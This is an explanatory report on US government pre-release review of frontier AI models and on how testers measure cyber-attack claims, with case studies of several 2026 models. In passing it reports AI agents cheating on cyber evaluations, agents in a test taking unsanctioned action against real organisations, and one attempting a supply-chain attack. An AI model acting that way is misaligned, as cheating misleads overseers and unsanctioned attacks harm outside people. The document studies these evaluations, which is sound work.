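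If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so two days would also satisfy the order. The period ends when partners receive the model, which may be well before the public release. If a company plans to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 20 October, the government could have it from 1 September, seven weeks before the public.

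The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so a bank or power company might get the model early to find weaknesses in its own systems. These partners can also help check the developer's claims, since a bank that runs the model on its own software learns whether the model finds serious flaws there.

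The order also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry work together to find and validate software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. This could be very useful for testing claims like Anthropic's estimate of thousands of serious flaws, because people outside the company would review the reports. Funding may be a problem, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse for 2027.

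Section 3 ends with a clause that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

Even if every step works, the process only determines whether a model is above or below a secret threshold, and most developers' claims are broader than that. A company could exaggerate its model's abilities by half and the model might still be above the threshold, so a correct designation would not reveal the exaggeration. Officials who have seen the underlying scores know more than someone who is told only that the model is covered.

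### The framework that nobody outside can read

By 3 August 2026 the agencies had finished the framework, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was unclassified but its benchmarks and thresholds were classified.

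Reports disagree about what the companies knew at that point. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A day later, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the draft was incomplete or changed afterwards. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it did, it may have changed the testing less than its secrecy suggested.

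In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). People familiar with the matter had told Politico that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones, so the NSA may want more access than the framework gives it.

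OpenAI was the first publicly confirmed participant after the framework was completed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive". According to the same article, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. Outsiders therefore can't check Altman's account of the government's review any better than they can check his claims about the model.

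Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested records on the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, then sued to get them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for companies that join the clearinghouse, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for these arrangements.

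The government withheld all the requested records on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld documents, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, so the main document exists. The government withheld it under three exemptions from the Act, one of which is for classified national security information. That exemption fits poorly with the August report that the framework itself was unclassified, unless officials classified it later or the file contains some of the secret thresholds.

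There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the government is not hiding a reliable safety test. In his view, the review mainly gives the government a head start on new abilities, including offensive ones that it would want to keep private anyway. This justifies hiding the test questions and results, but it is a less convincing reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners, since an attacker would gain little from either.

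De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release. She suggests that officials could publish a rough measure of computing power or capability that triggers a review and keep the tests classified. US export rules, she points out, have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. A good public measure of cyber ability would be harder to define than a key length and would need frequent revision, but even an imperfect one would let a developer know whether to expect a review.

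### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise to catch a mistake. For example, if the NSA's test missed a model's best methods of attack, the model would fall below the threshold, and the agency would probably not learn of its error until somebody used the model for an attack.

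The Director has to consult several other officials, but they are colleagues in the same administration, and the order does not require any of them to repeat the measurements. A better argument against using an outside judge is that the NSA knows more about cyber attacks than almost anyone, so an outsider might well do worse. That is a good reason to let the NSA write the test, but a second team might still find something to correct.

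Liu's proposal keeps the final decision with the government but adds independent assessment. The Defense Department would appoint as assessors some of the federally funded research centres that already do technical work for it, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

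These centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. An assessor whose main customer is the Pentagon may hesitate to report that a Pentagon agency has run a test badly. The extra step would also take time, as Liu concedes, and the government has a covered model for at most 30 days before partners get it. The assessors could avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark in advance, for instance by looking for faulty tasks and running it on models already on the market. They would then need the unreleased model only for a few spot checks.

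### Does the process amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects that the process is voluntary in name only. He cites events in June and July. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which Altman publicly called "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing system but argues that the steps together do, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that resists.

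Defenders can cite the order's clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service also says the order stops short of formal licensing. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed White House official who told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

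The clause prevents officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but the Commerce Department acted under its existing export powers, which another section of the order leaves untouched. The government therefore still has a way to stop a release, even if the order is voluntary. Developers will consider both facts when deciding whether to take part.

Conner's evidence is also limited because all of these events took place before the framework was finished. They show how the administration behaved without a settled procedure, and having a clear one might make such improvisation less common. The best test would be a case in which a developer declined a review, or released a model against the government's wishes, without suffering for it. No such case is publicly known. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner was still asking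 which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Smaller developers have a different complaint. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the government largely left out those who publish open-source models when it previewed the framework. They would find it hard to volunteer for a process whose terms they haven't read. This gap is strange because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

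The dispute also affects how much officials learn, because the risk of a delayed launch gives developers another reason to leave awkward early results out of their briefings. Conner himself thinks the government may sometimes need the power to restrict a model, and he wants Congress to grant that power openly and for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This would protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but they would still have a motive to play down what their models can do, so officials would need their own tests even more than they do now.

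## How does a test turn a claim into a measurement?

Suppose a company announces that its new model, Larch, can break into corporate networks by itself and is much better at it than the company's last model, Alder (both models are invented). The claim is hard to contradict because the company doesn't specify what kind of network, how often Larch succeeds or how much help it gets. A government tester has to turn the claim into a task that Larch either completes or doesn't, and then work out how much the result shows.

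Governments have started to publish guidance on how to run such tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance that drew on CAISI's work with American developers. In July, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The July guidance covers tests that a computer can grade, but not how to interpret the results or the special problems of agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. Many of its practices still apply to agents, and testers would run Larch as one.

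### From an announcement to a task

The tester might restate the claim to say that Larch, given a connection to a simulated company network and no human help, reaches the customer database in at least half of its attempts and more often than Alder. Either part could turn out to be false. The International Network wants testers to define what they are measuring before they start, and to note what the definition leaves out. This definition leaves out stealth, so Larch could pass the test even if a real company would easily detect the attack.

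A good definition also depends on who might misuse the model. The AI Security Institute wrote in its 2024 essay that if officials worry about inexperienced criminals, the prompts should be ones that such people would write. The institute had found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a poor result at breaking into websites is weak evidence of whether the model can move through an internal network.

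Testers should decide in advance which result would count as a pass. Otherwise they can call six successes in ten impressive or disappointing, depending on what they expected. The July guidance recommends preregistration, in which the team writes and approves its experiments and a draft of its report before it receives the model.

The tester has two main options for the task. A capture-the-flag challenge hides a short piece of text in a target system, and a program checks whether the model found it. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack. A hundred small challenges give more data for the money, but a range more directly tests the company's claim that Larch can break into networks.

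The tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because if both models always beat a range, or neither ever does, testers can't tell which model is better. Testers prefer private tasks because the solutions are unlikely to have been in Larch's training data. The guidance also warns that automatic grading can lead testers to measure whatever is easy to score by computer. A program can check whether Larch reached the database much more easily than it can judge how likely a security team would have been to notice.

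Testers can be more thorough when they have more time. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Light automated tests took one or two weeks, including checks and reporting. A worrying result would lead to tests with more manual work, which also lasted one or two weeks. If those raised concerns too, experts would probe the model for several weeks. This approach saves effort, but if the light tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody runs the deeper ones. The institute acknowledged that it did not yet know how often this would happen.

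### Fixing the version and getting its best performance

Testers need to record exactly which version of Larch they ran, on whose servers, and with what settings and safeguards. The same model can perform worse if the company hosting it uses a compressed copy or limits how much text it can handle at once. To catch such faults, the International Network suggests comparing a few practice results with the developer's published scores. This check is sensible as long as testers use it to look for faults and don't keep adjusting the test until their results match the developer's.

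Testers then try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, change settings such as how long the model reasons, and build software that lets it run programs and keep notes. They may also train it further on similar tasks or try to get past its safeguards. Without this work, they could easily conclude that a model lacks a skill when it failed because the prompt was badly worded.

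Elicitation can also make a model look too good. If testers spend a week adjusting Larch's instructions on the same network they will use for the final test, the instructions may only work there. The July guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. Larch's testers would need several practice networks and at least one that they had never used for tuning.

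Then they have to read what the model did. AISI staff analysed 6,390 records of test runs for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found problems including refusals and faults in tool use. A score alone would hide these problems. If Larch fails because its password-guessing program crashed, it scores the same zero as a model that couldn't work out what to do.

### Repeating the test and choosing a comparison

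Models often respond differently to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so one attempt shows very little. Testers start with a small run to find faults, then run each task several times. They also have to choose which figure to report. For a criminal who can keep trying, the relevant figure is the chance that Larch gets in at least once in, say, ten tries. A security firm that wants to use Larch every day will care more about its average success rate.

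A success rate means more when there is something to compare it with. If skilled people need 20 hours to get through the same network, a model that gets through it at all has done something substantial. METR (2026), a group that measures the abilities of AI agents, notes that comparing models with people makes it easier to predict how the models will do on entirely new tasks, but that many human comparisons stop being useful as models become very good. Testers also have to choose the people carefully, because professionals with internet access and a bonus for success will set a higher standard than bored students with neither.

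The comparison with Alder has a different weakness. Testers should score both models in the same way, but the instructions that suit one may not suit the other. If they spend three weeks getting the best out of Larch and reuse last year's result for Alder, part of Larch's lead will come from the testers' extra work. In its account of a joint exercise with other countries' institutes, AISI noted an earlier finding that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

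### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

Testers who have only the public product can measure what an ordinary customer could do with it. If the public version of Larch breaks into the network, the result is alarming because anyone with an account could repeat it. A failure is harder to interpret, because Larch may have lacked the skill or a filter may have stopped it. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that limits on how many requests a customer can send may prevent testers from collecting enough runs.

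Testing a version without safeguards removes much of this ambiguity. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse requests, and switch off the filters. If this version of Larch fails, it probably lacks the skill or the testers elicited it poorly. Testers can also run both versions. If the unrestricted one succeeds six times in ten and the public one never does, the safeguards probably stopped the public one, at least against the methods the testers tried.

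Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The developer may show customers only a summary, but the full text can help testers explain a failure. If Larch wrote that it had found the administrator's password and decided not to use it, it clearly had more skill than its score reflected. But the text can be incomplete, so testers can't conclude that Larch didn't think of something just because it didn't write it down.

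The deepest access is to the model's internal workings, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes as it handles a particular input). Even partial access is useful. If testers can see how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, they don't have to wait for a rare response to turn up by chance. If they can train the model further on examples of hacking, they may bring out an ability that prompts alone would miss. With full access, they can alter the computation itself to look for hidden abilities. If the model still fails after all of this, testers have the best evidence they can get that it lacks the ability, although some untried method might still work.

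Developers have reasons to withhold this kind of access. It could help someone steal or copy the model, and it takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk, for example by keeping the parameters on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled connection.

Access also includes time and information. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and another evaluator had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In less than a week, testers can rarely build new tests or repeat failed ones. But if testing takes a long time, the developer may change the model before release, and the result will then describe a version that nobody uses.

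Researchers define these levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as part of "black-box" access, the most basic kind. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, borrows their levels but puts the raw chain of thought one level higher. So a developer that promises black-box access may not be promising to share the raw chain of thought. Hurel and colleagues also report that experts have not agreed on a minimum level of access for outside evaluations.

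### How much computing should the model get?

A model works through a long task by producing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token costs money. Testers therefore set a token limit, and they count a model that reaches it as having failed, even if it was about to succeed. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models need large token budgets for hacking tests to reveal what they can do. AISI followed up on 3 July with *More compute, more capability*, a briefing on a wider set of tasks.

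The technical paper behind the briefing is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The team ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added earlier AISI results from two sets of cyber tests. The study covered 12 models in total, though only two took every test. Each model made five separate attempts at each task, with a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The team then plotted how the score rose as the model used more tokens.

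In AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. On The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with less than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million would have reported that every model failed to finish the range.

AISI also measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, which made progress look faster at the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper, so the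 horizon doubled in a little under two-thirds of the time. An intelligence analyst who relied on tests with the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both the current models and the next ones.

If a model's score is still rising when the test's budget runs out, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised the consequence for policymakers: low-budget tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

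But the effect is much smaller in some fields. McFadyen and colleagues compared their large token budgets with the upper end of those already used in published tests. The extra tokens added about 12 percentage points on two benchmarks, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but the gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains were 1.3 and 0.3 points on two software benchmarks and 0.3 on a medical one. The briefing's figure for software is much bigger, about 25%, because it starts from a budget of only 1 million tokens.

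The scoring was also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. In some runs the testers told the model whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but less realistic for a difficult exam question. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added about 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

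The right budget depends on the claim. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more on an attack than a teenager could, so testers worried about an intelligence service need a much larger budget. METR suggests that a single score is enough if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. Larch's testers should therefore add a budget, such as 50 million tokens per attempt, to their restated claim and report how the success rate changed as spending rose to that level.

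### What ten attempts can show

Suppose that the testers run each model ten times on the range. Alder reaches the database three times and Larch six, so Larch looks twice as good. To find out how much of this could be luck, they can calculate a Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate and n the number of attempts, the interval runs between the two values of

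( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The 95% means that if testers used the method over and over, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For Alder, with p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is about 11% to 60%. For Larch, with p = 0.6, it is about 31% to 83%.

The intervals overlap a lot. Overlap doesn't always rule out a real difference, but comparing the two models directly is no more decisive here. Two equally good models with nine successes between them in twenty attempts would split those successes at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. These runs alone therefore don't show that Larch is better, though they favour it somewhat. An analyst who initially considered every success rate equally likely for each model would now put the chance that Larch is better at about 90%. The runs also don't settle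 whether Larch succeeds at least half the time, since its interval extends well below and well above 50%.

More attempts would narrow the intervals. With 30 successes in 100 for Alder and 60 in 100 for Larch, they would be about 22% to 40% and 50% to 69%. But a hundred attempts at up to 50 million tokens each would use up to 5 billion tokens per model. AISI has released a tool to use tokens more efficiently, which continues a test where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is already good enough.

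Now suppose that the testers also try Larch on a better defended network, and it fails all ten times. It would be tempting to report that Larch can't do it. But if the true success rate were r, the chance of ten failures in a row would be (1 − r)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% only when r is about 26%, so any rate up to there remains plausible at the 95% level (this is a one-sided limit, as the testers only want to know how high the rate could be). In general, after n failures and no successes, the upper limit is

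1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To get the limit below 5%, the testers would need 59 failures in a row. A low limit matters because an attacker can also try repeatedly. If Larch's true rate were 20%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have an 89% chance of getting in at least once, and the testers would still have had about an 11% chance of seeing only failures in ten attempts of their own.

Many published results use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n ), which works badly for small tests. With no successes in ten attempts, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that Larch could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the formula on thousands of simulated tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or a Bayesian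 equivalent.

Even a correct interval covers only chance variation on this particular network, and Larch might do better or worse on a different one. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the tasks in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider class of tasks they are meant to represent. It uses statistical models to estimate how hard each task is and how much of the variation comes from different sources. But no such calculation can correct for a broken tool or a budget that was too small.

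### How far should a result change an analyst's mind?

An analyst in a ministry mostly wants to know whether Larch has the ability at all. Say that she begins at 50%, and that the testers have fixed a pass mark. How far she should move depends on two properties of the test. One is its detection rate, d, the chance that a model with the ability passes. The other is its false-positive rate, f, the chance that a model without the ability passes anyway. If q is her starting probability, Bayes' rule gives

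after a pass: qd ÷ ( qd + (1 − q)f )

after a fail: q(1 − d) ÷ ( q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f) )

For example, if 100 of 200 models have the ability, a test with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate passes 80 of those 100 and 5 of the others. So 80 of the 85 models that pass, or 94%, have the ability. Of the 115 that fail, 20, or about 17%, also have it.

Now suppose the test is less thorough, with a smaller budget or less time for elicitation, and detects only 40% of the models that have the capability. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for a real government test.

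| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Analyst's belief after a pass | Analyst's belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

The weaker test barely changes the meaning of a pass, but it makes a failure much less informative. A failure lowers the analyst's estimate only from 50% to 39%. A second failure would lower it to about 29%, but only if the second test were independent of the first. If the testers used the same instructions and the same small budget, Larch would probably fail again for the same reason, so her estimate should hardly change.

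A success can therefore be stronger evidence for a capability claim than a failure is against one. A model rarely gets through a whole network by accident, but it can fail for many reasons unrelated to its skill.

This asymmetry exists only if false passes are rare, and testers can't assume they are. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test system, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If the false-positive rate in the example rose to 20%, with detection still at 80%, the analyst's estimate would be 80% after a pass and 20% after a fail, and the asymmetry would disappear. Before they rely on a pass, testers need to read the record of the run and confirm that Larch actually broke in.

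For a safety claim, the asymmetry is reversed. If the company had announced that Larch could not break into networks, one genuine success would refute the claim, while failures would support it only gradually. A government checking such a claim should spend its money on better detection, through larger budgets, more time and versions without safeguards. In the example, raising the detection rate from 40% to 80% moves the analyst's belief after a pass by only five points, but after a fail it cuts the remaining chance that Larch is dangerous by more than half.

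## What happened when governments tested specific claims?

Governments have published only a few tests that outsiders can compare with a developer's specific claims. The American and British institutes first tested unreleased models together in 2024, and AISI published the results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. The most informative cases are from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI claimed their models could break into well-protected software.

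A test can confirm a claim, contradict it, or show that it holds only under certain conditions. Sometimes the testers measure something else and leave the claim untested.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in real software and that the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", meaning both finding flaws and working out how to exploit them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats these skills separately because a model may be good at one and ordinary at the other. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

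AISI began testing before this limited release and published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within two weeks of the announcement. The tests included capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI averaged this figure over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

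AISI also ran the model on The Last Ones, the cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its 32 steps run from exploring a simulated company network to taking complete control of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

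Models completed six more steps on average, a moderate improvement, but they also went from never finishing to finishing about a third of the time. The second change matters more because an attacker has to finish to control the whole network.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an organisation that runs industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this. The model got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

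AISI later received a newer version of the same model and reported the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so luck is less likely to explain the whole improvement.

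According to Epoch AI, Glasswing partners received the newer version on 7 April, and the older one was an internal checkpoint, a copy saved during development. If so, AISI's first figures described a weaker model than the one the partners already had, and anyone who relied on those figures until May would have underestimated Mythos Preview. One drawback of early access is that testers may get an unfinished model.

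### What the range could and could not show

AISI's range is a simulated network with no people defending it, and it lacks security software that real companies often have. The model is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it network access at the start, so the test did not measure whether it could break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was inside, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. To find out, AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses.

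Some of the test's limits may have made the model look weaker than it was. For example, the model was still improving when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens. But AISI later found cheating in its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to discount the results, though it is unclear how much the cheating affected the Mythos figures.

The range did not test Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of flaws in software people use every day. AISI built the network with weaknesses for the model to find, so a model could do well on the range without being able to find a new flaw in a web browser. The result also can't show whether the estimate of thousands was right or whether the flaws were as severe as Anthropic thought.

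AISI's test also could not show whether Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release. That depends partly on how many real networks are as poorly defended as the simulated one, and on whether safeguards would have stopped criminals from using the model. But the result makes Anthropic's caution easier to understand, since many organisations are slow to install updates.

### Were the Mythos claims hype?

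Critics had accused Anthropic of using a safety warning as marketing, and AISI's first results did not end the argument. The journalist Tom Quinn wrote that the threat Anthropic described was still uncertain, because AISI had been unable to determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Quinn reported this caveat accurately, but AISI had not ruled out such attacks, and it also called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

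By June, Epoch AI had enough public evidence to judge the two skills separately, and it found a clear jump in exploiting known flaws. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The index is not fully independent of the claims and tests it helps to check, because it includes AISI's challenges and ranges and a benchmark that Anthropic created.

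The evidence on discovering flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase could support Anthropic's claim, but it may also reflect greater effort. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model.

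Curl, a widely used software library, was a harder test for Mythos Preview. Few programs have had as many security audits, and curl's maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it, so AISLE's claim is weaker evidence than the curl results.

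Some organisations in Project Glasswing were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. That result included OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so it is better evidence about frontier AI in general than about Mythos.

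Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This could still make a big practical difference, because people have to check each report before they fix anything. But it is a smaller advance than the leap in discovery that Anthropic claimed.

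So the charge of hype is mostly wrong about exploiting flaws but has some merit about finding them. The evidence about finding flaws came from companies and volunteer maintainers, not from a government.

### GPT-5.5

Anthropic's critics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 around the start of May. The testing probably began before release, since Narayan told MPs that AISI had evaluated all of OpenAI's recent core models before deployment.

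AISI's figures partly supported the critics. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges. It finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, but the version that Anthropic's partners received finished it six times. According to Epoch AI, some of the comparisons that showed the two models performing equally had used the weaker version of Mythos Preview. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, less than half of Mythos Preview's lead.

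Another difficulty was that the tests were becoming too easy for both models. AISI has a set of narrow cyber tasks for which it knows or estimates how long a human expert would need. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and none would take longer than 12. Even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

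These results show that both models are ahead of the trend AISI estimated in February, in which the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. But because both models got almost everything right, the scores can't show how far ahead they are or which is better.

The critics' argument also has a logical problem, because a rival's similar result doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated what its model could do. If two companies make a similar advance within weeks of each other, the advance is probably real, and the first company's lead was just smaller than it seemed. An official who believed Anthropic in April would have been right to worry about AI hacking, though not to assume that only one company could do it.

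The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is also weak evidence, because OpenAI had put filters on the public version and victims of a break-in often don't notice it for months.

There is little public evidence about those filters. Maynard told MPs in July that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration. AISI's cyber results show what the model can do but not how well OpenAI's safeguards prevent misuse, so the public evidence doesn't address any claim that the safeguards work.

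### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI claimed that Astra was far better at hacking than its earlier models and also better behaved. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety policy. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated a model Critical. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

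In the same statement, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date". An aligned model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI based the claim on tests in which Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect explicit restrictions and stay within the scope of its task.

Much of the evidence for the Critical rating came from OpenAI's own experts. They had Astra attack a web browser and an operating system, both well protected, and supervised it without giving it ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the official version's protections, so they had Astra attack the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

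Irregular, a private security laboratory, got more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a sharp increase in ability, with Astra solving 86 of 226 difficult challenges where GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which had every available protection in place. This may not conflict with OpenAI's rating, because "hardened" can mean different degrees of protection. Still, OpenAI's definition of the rating requires success against many hardened systems, and the company's most detailed demonstrations covered only one browser and one operating system.

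AISI tested Astra before release, but its published results concern the model's conduct rather than its Critical rating. OpenAI summarised them in the system card on 3 September, the day it began releasing Astra, and AISI published its own account on 28 September. AISI had designed the test after several cases in which models attacked real software projects without permission. One case occurred in AISI's own laboratory, where AI agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI later examined why one of the agents, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on).

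AISI simulated a hacking exercise to see whether Astra would stick to the exercise or attack unrelated outsiders. The exercise was hard, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet connection seemed to be on by accident. Other language models generated the response to everything Astra did, so it could not harm anyone.

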